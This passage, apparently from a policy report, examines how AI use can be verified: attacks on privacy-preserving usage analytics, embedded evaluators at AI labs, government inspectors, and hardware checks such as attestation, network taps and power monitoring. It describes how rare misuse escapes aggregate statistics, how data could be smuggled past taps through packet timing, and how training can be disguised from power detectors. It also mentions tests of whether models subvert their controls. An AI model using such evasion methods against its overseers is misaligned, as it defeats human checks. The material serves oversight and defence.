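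In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a more active attacker, who adds his own conversations to the data and then reads the published descriptions. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, not Anthropic's live system. They invented 100 medical conversations and mixed each in turn with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's medical history.

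The most vulnerable version of the copied system ran on Qwen, a family of freely downloadable models. There, the attacker extracted the disease of 65% of the targets and was nearly always right when he gave an answer. When the copy ran on Claude models, he succeeded with equal confidence for 17% of the targets. With 100,000 conversations in the data, the figure for Claude fell to 2%, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. In a separate test across four families of models, the automated privacy review flagged none of the 163 descriptions that gave away a disease.

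When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of this type of attack but questioned whether it was feasible. It also said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In its August appendix, Anthropic argues that the effort of planting conversations would be "far out of proportion to the reward", because an attacker would not know a study's questions or dates in advance and the planted conversations would have to be selected by random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know how a study works, and that people who abuse AI services already create conversations in bulk.

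Random sampling is Anthropic's best defence. Suppose a study includes one conversation in 1,000. To get 49 of his own into the sample, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000, and there would still be only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sample included the target's conversation, which the experiment always included. Anthropic is therefore probably right that this is a poor way to learn about a particular person. But as its critics correctly point out, nobody can state how much protection the tool gives, because that depends partly on how well a language model follows instructions to leave things out.

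### Twenty-five cases in 250,000

Raising the minimum group size for published statistics makes attacks on users' privacy harder, but it also removes information about unusual uses. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether published descriptions of groups of conversations leak private details. This small experiment used 3,000 invented conversations, many of which contained a planted email address, phone number or similar string. When the descriptions quoted examples from the conversations, those for 50 of the 52 groups with planted strings leaked at least one.

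Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per group and masked anything that looked like a planted string or contact detail. This stopped the leaks, but the minimum group size cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The 22 removed groups had contained only about 7% of the planted strings, so they probably held a similar share of the conversations.

That is acceptable for learning what most people do with a chatbot, but a forbidden use is likely to be in one of the small groups. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves compiling a file on a political organiser. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 such conversations. Annamalai and colleagues use a minimum group size of 50 as an example. With that minimum, the 25 conversations could not form a published group of their own, and the results would look the same as if nobody had compiled such a file.

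| How common the use is | Expected cases in 250,000 | Enough for a group of 50? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | Yes |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50 | About half the time |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | Almost never |
| 1 in 250,000 | 1 | Never |

A larger sample would help. With about 630,000 conversations, a researcher would have a 95% chance of getting at least 50 cases of the 1-in-10,000 use. But the software would also have to recognise them as the same use, even though people word similar requests differently.

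The 25 cases might instead end up in a large group with a harmless title. Suppose they join 4,975 ordinary requests to summarise messages. If Claude writes the description from 50 answers drawn at random, the chance that any of the 25 are included is about 22%. Even if one were included, Claude would probably not mention it, because the description is meant to cover what most of the group has in common.

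The agency's second team would be hidden for another reason, which is that it uses only a few accounts. In the earlier example, 50 of the agency's 100,000 monthly prompts were for political surveillance. If an inspector ran all 100,000 through the tool and treated each prompt as a conversation, the 50 would just reach the minimum number of conversations. But the tool would still remove them because they fell short of the minimum number of accounts. The team could send 5,000 such prompts and still not appear as a separate group.

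Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can't find rare behaviour, establish what a user intended or prove that something never happened. Anthropic's safety staff can find rare behaviour because they run the tool without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy review, and they can link the results to individual accounts. This is how they found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

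Anthropic keeps the number of groups in its analyses secret, because knowing the number would help abusers work out how much they could do without forming a distinct group. A supplier can therefore find small-scale misuse that its published statistics leave out, as it can with classifiers that flag individual accounts.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a published result. Software usually achieves this by adding random noise. Let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, and let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

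Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stricter privacy. Adding or removing one conversation can make a result at most e^ε times as likely, where e is about 2.718. That limit is about 1.11 times at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 times at ε = 1. The δ term is a small allowance for exceptions to the limit, often something like 1 in 100,000.

Suppose a regulator asks the agency how many of its prompts concerned political organisers, and software adds a standard kind of noise to the true count, with ε = 1 and δ = 0. The published count will be 1 or more about 27% of the time if the true count is 0, and about 73% of the time if the true count is 1. The second probability is e times the first, the largest ratio these settings allow. A published count of 1 is therefore weak evidence that anyone broke the rule.

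Usage statistics that hide whether any individual prompt is in the data can't reliably reveal a single forbidden prompt. Better engineering can't change this, because a published count that revealed the forbidden prompt would also reveal that this prompt was in the data.

The same noise would have little effect on a count of 25. The published figure would fall between 20 and 30 more than 99% of the time, whereas a minimum group size of 50 would have hidden the count entirely. This works only if the regulator knows in advance what to count and the software can recognise it. The guarantee applies to each prompt separately, so an analyst who had written all 25 would get much less protection. The software would have to add far more noise to hide all his work.

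*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google Research, applies differential privacy to the harder task of finding topics that nobody had listed in advance. Like Clio, it starts by summarising each conversation. It then groups the conversations, adding noise when it chooses each group's centre and measures its size, and skips any group whose noisy size is too small.

Urania also prevents the model that writes the descriptions from seeing the conversations. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of around 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the description from the most frequent keywords alone. The privacy guarantee therefore does not depend on a model following an instruction to omit personal details.

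Urania's privacy protection removes much of the detail. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public set of chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those found by a simplified version of Clio. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania captured about 72% of the topics and produced about 3,700 groups. At the strictest, it captured about 8% and produced 300. A slightly stricter setting than the loosest removed only 11% of the groups but reduced topic coverage to 46%. This suggests that the noise removes some types of conversation much sooner than others. The researchers couldn't determine which types, but rare topics seem likely.

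Even the strictest setting gave a fairly weak formal guarantee. Its separate privacy allowances add up to an ε of about 5, which means that including one conversation could make a given result up to roughly 150 times as likely. At the loosest setting, they add up to about 17, and the result could be up to around 24 million times as likely. These are worst-case limits, and the actual leakage may be much smaller.

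A language model acting as judge preferred Urania's descriptions to the ordinary ones 62 to 70% of the time, though it gave each kind an average score below 1.4 out of 5.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania with an ε of 25. Depending on the model, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. One reason is that the noise can add a disease to a group's description even if nobody in the group mentioned it. This protects patients but could mislead an inspector, who might see "protest" among a group's keywords and investigate conversations that never happened.

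### What other companies publish

OpenAI sorts conversations into categories that it chooses in advance. Annamalai and colleagues describe the method used in OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use. Software removes personal details, five classifiers assign labels from fixed lists of up to 333 labels, and OpenAI publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Because the labels are fixed, the results are easier to compare over time than Clio's, whose groups change. But readers can learn only about uses that OpenAI thought to include, and the 100-user minimum would hide a small team's use as effectively as Anthropic's rules do.

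OpenAI now regularly releases data through a service called Signals, which it says covers regions, age groups and types of task. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* uses figures up to June 2026 and compares users' ages across 111 countries. Google and Microsoft also published studies in 2026. Google's ATLAS project studies the use of its Gemini models in the economy, and a Microsoft study covers health questions put to its Copilot assistant. Both remove personal details automatically before a language model summarises the conversations.

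Unlike Anthropic's pilot, OpenAI's published data include business customers. A separate collection, Enterprise Signals, covers different industries and business functions. AiNews reports that automated systems classified the messages and that no OpenAI employee reviewed an individual business or API customer's data for the analysis. The results are not broken down by company, as business customers would expect, so an outsider can't look up what any one of them uses AI for.

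Many of the business figures measure only volume. LeadDev, citing OpenAI's enterprise study, reports that ChatGPT messages had grown eightfold since November 2024, and that each organisation's API use of reasoning models, measured by the amount of text processed, had grown 320-fold. heise online's *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies* adds that OpenAI had sold seven million business seats. These figures show that organisations are using the models much more, but they don't distinguish an agency processing benefit claims from one watching organisers.

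Some government use can't appear in a supplier's statistics. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, so it could not count them, and a supplier has the same problem whenever an agency runs a local copy. The agency would have to produce the statistics itself, for example by publishing the number of prompts each month that lacked a valid case number, with a little noise added. This would reveal almost nothing about any one person's messages, and a sudden rise would give a regulator a reason to investigate. But the regulator would first need some assurance that the agency had counted every prompt.

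## Auditors and assessors with inside access

A regulator who doubts the agency's count of its prompts could visit and check. An *inspection* is access that the inspected party does not fully control. If the agency chooses which logs she reads, when she reads them and which staff member accompanies her, she is getting a demonstration. Most of the access that AI companies have given outsiders so far falls somewhere between an inspection and a demonstration.

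### What an inspector needs

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether anyone at the agency uses the model for political surveillance. Her scope has to include the second team, because she could inspect the fraud unit flawlessly and find nothing. She also needs to be able to inspect without much warning. The agency's contract lets the supplier inspect logs on 30 days' notice, so if the agency deletes its logs after 30 days, every entry from before the notice will be gone when the inspection starts.

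An auditor needs the raw log and the case files to compare it with, because a summary of the log may leave out an individual analyst's use of the system. If she depends on the agency she is auditing for her next contract, she has a reason to read ambiguous prompts charitably, and if she can't publish her findings, the public will learn only what the agency chooses to release.

An inspector who works on site for months loses the element of surprise, but she sees ordinary working days. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly planned to stage a single visit, which is much easier than staging months of daily work.

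### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator that also took part in its usage-data pilot. Six METR staff now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

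The first major findings appeared three weeks later, from an assessment that METR had begun in August, so most of the work predates the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This is a question about actual use, which outsiders have rarely had the access to investigate inside an AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

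METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

The evaluators could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic had reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a confidential version of that report gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly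 two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but nobody outside could have known how close the estimate was to 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

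Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the November assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR said it had removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report, because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote. The risk of helping rivals is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to keep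 it from a committee that could agree to read it in private.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar problems. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good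 Evaluators* that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, by Transluce staff whom OpenAI must approve. They can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids them to publish any results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

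Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts how it can use conversations with employees. If the assessors are approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an approved engineer told the assessors that one team runs an internal model with its monitor switched off, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. This rule keeps unverified claims out of the report, but Apollo could still use the tip to decide where to look. If OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

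| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access; the first major report covered AI's role in research | One agreed area for each assessor |
| Surprise | Long-term presence on site | Presence on site, with prior approval for Transluce's staff and for the employees Apollo may freely talk to |
| Raw records | Internal data on computing, headcount and AI use | Varies: training records, transcripts, monitoring records; no internal Slack messages |
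| Funding | No payment; free use of models | No payment to Transluce or METR |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were "very narrow" and that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz is glad the pilots are happening but does not think they meet Altman's promise. His view seems right given Transluce's own description. Transluce and Apollo are unlikely to publish findings before 2027.

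OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for a security flaw. But if assessors found a forbidden use, the company could stop it before anyone outside heard, then truthfully report that it was complying.

Both companies offered this access voluntarily, so neither arrangement is a full inspection. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closer to one, because METR's staff can pursue a question across internal systems without negotiating each step.

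### What assessors can't see from inside a laboratory

Embedded assessors have the most to offer in examining a company's internal use of its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before a model's release. But the OpenAI pilots mostly concern how the models behave, rather than which projects staff use them for. Apollo, for example, will test the claim that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use.

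Customers' use is much harder to inspect. Anthropic's employees could not read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, so an evaluator with the same access couldn't either. Nor could such an evaluator read the prompts of any other customer that runs a local copy. Even where prompts pass through the supplier's computers, confidentiality promises to customers may prevent assessors from reading them.

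They could still settle some disputes about the supplier's side of a deployment. An assessor with the right clearance could find out whether OpenAI receives the results of its classifiers on the Pentagon's network, and whether anyone reads them. She could also check which version of the disputed contract the parties signed. None of the scopes OpenAI has announced includes these questions.

### Who can inspect secret uses

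Most of the people who can examine classified or police uses of AI work for the state. In the United States, every large federal agency has an inspector general, including the CIA and the NSA. The law entitles these officials to their agencies' records and lets most of them subpoena documents from contractors. The inspector general in the running example could obtain analyst 22's prompts, look for the matching case files and ask him why he wanted the organisers' messages.

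Inspectors general have inside access, but the executive branch can block some of their inquiries or dismiss them. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but must explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general who had sued.

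GAO works for Congress, so an agency head can't dismiss its auditors, some of whom have security clearances. Its comparison of the tax agency's inventory with internal records shows how much this access adds. GAO has had more trouble getting information from intelligence agencies. The congressional intelligence committees can demand classified briefings and cut a programme's budget, but their members have few staff with clearances and have to know what to ask about.

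Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), led by a senior judge, oversees how intelligence agencies, police forces and other public bodies use covert powers such as intercepting messages. Its inspectors examine records on site, and officials have a legal duty to give them the information they need. The commissioner reports each year to the prime minister, who lays the report before Parliament but can leave out passages that would harm national security. If a serious error significantly harmed someone and the commissioner considers disclosure to be in the public interest, he must tell that person, who may not have known about the surveillance.

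IPCO's remit depends on which legal power officials use, whether or not they use AI. Its inspectors could examine what happens to intercepted messages in a program that summarises them, but they might have no authority over a similar program that works on data bought from a broker.

### Fifty thousand gunshot alerts

Reports on classified uses are usually classified too, so the best public examples come from ordinary policing. In August 2021, Chicago's Office of Inspector General published a review of how the city's police used ShotSpotter. Microphones around the city pick up loud bangs, software works out where they came from and whether they sound like gunfire, and ShotSpotter's staff check the result before the police receive an alert.

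The inspector general's team compared the city's records of 50,176 alerts for confirmed or probable gunshots between January 2020 and May 2021 with what officers recorded when they responded. Officers had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. The team also examined the reports that officers write after stopping someone, and could link 1,056 alerts, about 2%, directly to a stop. Some officers cited the general frequency of alerts in an area as one of their reasons for stopping or searching a person.

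ShotSpotter sells alerts about particular gunshots, so neither its product description nor a count of its alerts would have revealed this use. The team found it by reading officers' written accounts of their decisions, which logs of a system's output don't contain.

The 9.1% is the share of alerts that led to evidence of gun crime, not the share that were accurate. Many of the other alerts could have been real gunshots, because people who fire guns tend to leave and officers may miss the cartridge cases. ShotSpotter correctly objected that the review had not measured accuracy. The inspector general concluded that alerts rarely led to evidence of gun crime, but acknowledged that poor record-keeping might have hidden some cases.

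### When the inspector moves in

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. He also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant that close to a client would probably have to step aside.

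METR assessed AI agents inside four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It admitted in the report that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process and some of its claims.

METR's record at Anthropic is better than this might suggest. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Anthropic later gave METR more access. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, so its criticism did Anthropic little harm and was a much easier test than a finding that would delay a profitable model.

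Bank supervision also shows that legal powers don't prevent dependence. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its work. He found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, and one employee told him of seeing "capture" set in within three weeks. US bank regulators have several safeguards against this:

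- Examiners have a legal right to enter, so a bank can't end the arrangement after a bad report.
- Regulators rotate lead examiners between banks.
- Examiners generally can't own shares in the banks they examine, and there are limits on their borrowing from them.
- Senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised.

AI evaluators have adopted some of these ideas. METR takes no funding from AI companies, apart from free use of their models, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, and OpenAI has a protocol for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. The protocol will matter for Goodfire, which OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion.

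Evaluators disagree about pay. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that companies should compensate them fairly, while Transluce is working at OpenAI without a fee. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Banking has a partial safeguard against payment influencing findings. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its funding from fees those banks pay, and a bank can't withhold its fee because it dislikes a finding. But a bank can switch regulators by changing its charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007, so a regulator that depends on banks' fees still has a reason to please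 them. AI companies could avoid this problem by paying into a common fund that assigned the evaluators.

A legal right to stay is the most important safeguard METR lacks. Publicity gives it some protection, because a company that threw out evaluators after a critical report would look terrible. But the company could instead narrow their access a little each time the agreement came up for renewal.

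In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Her objection is weaker for limits on use, because finding out whether engineers ran a model on a forbidden project is closer to checking records, whereas judging whether the model is secretly hostile takes contested science. Assessors would still need to read the usage logs and question the engineers without asking the company's permission each time.

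## Technical evidence of what ran on the hardware

An assessor who can read every log still depends on the software that wrote the logs, which the operator can switch off. Researchers are therefore looking for evidence in the machines themselves: signed statements from the chips, the data passing through the cables and the electricity the chips draw. These methods improved a lot in 2026. They are increasingly good at establishing what a machine computed, but they reveal very little about what the computation was for.

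Baker and colleagues, who divided the IAEA's test of declarations into four questions, also describe six layers of verification that could answer those questions. Each layer, if fully built, could in principle verify compliance alone, so a cheat would have to get past all six. The last column of the table uses the five levels of use: workload, model, task, purpose and effect.

| Layer | How it would work | Level it could reach |
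|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip reports or logs what it runs | Model, and task if it logs prompts |
| Network taps | Separate devices record the data that chips exchange | Task, once someone opens the records |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Workload from the meters; model and task from the repeated work |
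| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Purpose and effect |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Purpose and effect |
| National intelligence | States use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Any level, but unpredictably |

Baker and colleagues expect that operators could circumvent the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The layers that rely on people need much less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are.

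### Signed statements from the chip

Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment* or enclave, whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. *Attestation* is a signed statement by the hardware about which software it is running there. If a regulator required it from the agency, it would work like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip, where ordinary software can't read it.
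2. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the program and the model that the agency has loaded.
3. The regulator sends a new random number, and the chip signs this number together with the hash. The number stops the agency from reusing an old statement.
4. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the version it approved.

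This evidence can show which model ran. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) concludes that attestation could expose even a deliberately concealed change of model, as long as the provider set up the enclave honestly. Attestation could also help show what task the model was used for. If the approved program logs every prompt, the agency can't switch logging off without changing the program, and the hash would then no longer match. But the second team could still use a different machine, which the attestation wouldn't cover.

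The regulator also has to trust more companies. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that attestation still requires trust, now in the chip's manufacturer and whoever checks the signatures. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a case where this was a problem. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on verifying AI, evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave so that neither AVERI nor Google had to reveal confidential material. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust the company whose model it was testing.

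An agency and its regulator might both trust a large chipmaker, but rival states probably would not. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that they would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone their own. Naci Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, and has written or co-written several of the proposals for verification that doesn't require this trust.

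Large models can also exceed the protected memory of a single enclave, as Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. In their system, the provider runs the model at full speed on ordinary hardware and gives the customer hashes of the intermediate results at set points. The customer later chooses some of the blocks of computation between those points, and an enclave reruns only those blocks. This catches a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model, and the model never leaves the provider's premises. However, the enclave accepts small numerical differences, so a dishonest provider could still alter the computation slightly without being caught.

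### Hashes of everything in the cable

A hash that someone sends to an outsider in advance, like the agency's daily hash of its log, is a *cryptographic commitment*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes making such commitments to all the traffic entering or leaving a data centre, so that the evidence does not depend on what the operator's software records.

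A splitter divides the light in each optical fibre and sends a copy to the inspector's device, the network tap. The tap hashes the data in small groups and sends the inspector only the hashes. A second splitter lets the operator check that nothing else is leaving the building. The operator keeps the original data and must produce it if the inspector asks. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, but both have to trust the splitters. These are simple optical parts without software, so each side can take one apart to check it.

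It is harder to stop the operator from smuggling results past the tap, for example by encoding them in the spacing between packets of data. The proposed device therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites unused fields in their headers. Some of those fields need random numbers, and whoever picked the numbers could hide a message in them, so the two sides pick them together. Each side commits to a string of bits, both reveal their strings, and the device writes 1 where the strings differ and 0 where they agree. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can control the result because each commits before seeing the other's string.

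Some information would still get out, because language models choose their words partly at random and small numerical differences between runs leave an inspector unsure which exact answer to expect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that hidden messages could still carry about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). In a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a very large model in under three days.

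That is a worst case, and the design mainly aims to prevent such large thefts and secret training projects. It would do less to stop small leaks. By the same arithmetic, eight chips at the agency could leak 1,600 bits a second, enough to send out a watch list of 300 names in less than half a minute.

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the outer edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost. Tapping the connections between chips inside is harder because they carry far more data. Nobody has yet shown that a complete tap works. A software simulation of one handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion.

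The hashes show only that some data crossed the cable at 09:20. The hashed data contains the prompt and the answer, so a tap can help outsiders check what the task was if the operator must disclose its records and someone can establish whether they are true.

### Repeating the calculation

A verifier can check a record by giving the same prompt to the same model and comparing the answers. Until recently, the answers often differed slightly even when everyone was honest, because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many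 requests it is processing at once.

Cankaya (2026) showed in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that these differences are mostly predictable. He ran widely used, unmodified software on several types of NVIDIA chip, and repeated runs under the same conditions matched to the last bit. The exceptions were some compressed models, whose code added partial results in whatever order they finished.

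He then wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of the AI chip. For one of the two main kinds of block in a small language model, the imitation matched the real intermediate results exactly on four types of chip. For the other kind, which is more complicated, it matched all 71 million values he compared. An inspector could therefore check an answer exactly without owning the same hardware. The operator would have to record five things:

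- the type of chip
- the exact model, including any compression
- how it divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests it processed together at each step

The last item is itself useful evidence, because an unreported request slipped in among the reported ones would often change the final digits of the other answers. Exact recomputation would also prevent most of the leakage through the taps, because no one could hide a message in small differences between answers if the inspector knew exactly which answer to expect.

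The check takes modest computing power because an inspector needs to repeat only a sample. Cankaya considers 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, sent to a model that uses 100 billion parameters (its internal numbers) for each token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three server processors for a day. He expects imitating the chip to increase this at least tenfold, to about thirty processors or more.

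His results cover only NVIDIA chips, and only running models, not training them. The imitation program also does not yet handle the "mixture of experts" design that most leading models use, although he found that the design uses no new kind of arithmetic.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a looser test. The operator would have to show that a randomly chosen output is close to what a permitted computation would have produced from the recorded inputs. A closer match leaves less room for hidden results. The test could work even where exact recomputation fails, but an inspector would have to decide how much unexplained information to tolerate.

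An operator can also prove cryptographically that it did the calculation correctly, so that nobody has to repeat it. Full proofs are still slow, taking around 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) reduce this to milliseconds in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. In their method, the operator commits to every intermediate value, and the customer checks a few randomly chosen paths from the answer back to the prompt. However, each check reveals some of the model's internal values, and the method mainly catches operators that substitute a substantially different model.

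A valid proof can also mislead. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a provider can choose a large model's parameters so that its calculation reduces to that of a much smaller model, and the proof will still be correct. This matters when a customer pays for a large model or when a treaty relies on counting computing power.

### Reading the current

Recomputation can confirm that the declared work took place, but the same chips may also have done other work. A power meter could help detect this undeclared work, since every calculation uses electricity. Another advantage is that an inspector can own the meter and attach it to the outside of the machine.

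In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200, a high-end AI chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, sampling the current ten million times a second. In each, the chip trained or ran one of 17 openly available language models or did one of 25 other things, including sitting idle. A classifier decided whether each recording showed AI work and, if so, whether it was training or inference. It was right 97% of the time when tested on models it had not seen before.

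They also made 680 recordings in which they disguised training as inference, using four methods. The table shows how often three versions of the detector recognised the training.

| Detector | Three of the disguises | The hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on ordinary recordings | 74–100% | 30–74% |
| Also trained on the other disguises, but not the one under test | At least 99% | 48–88% |
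| The same, with an extra rule | Not needed | At least 98% |

The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, so even a successful one would be expensive. The extra rule is encouraging, but the researchers developed it after seeing which disguise was hard to detect, and a determined state would keep looking for a fifth disguise that the rule doesn't catch.

Chips also measure their own power use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used such built-in readings to recognise training with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of chip, a much broader test than one on a single H200. But the readings reach the inspector through software that the operator controls, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a dishonest operator could replay old readings.

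*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes a detector that learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. On another H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden in declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours.

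The detector's accuracy depends on the recordings it learns from. If they include forbidden training, the detector can stop raising alarms without the inspector seeing any sign that it has failed. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recordings and to test the detector regularly with work they know to be forbidden. He used one small model, while a real operator might have to declare and record hundreds of kinds of work.

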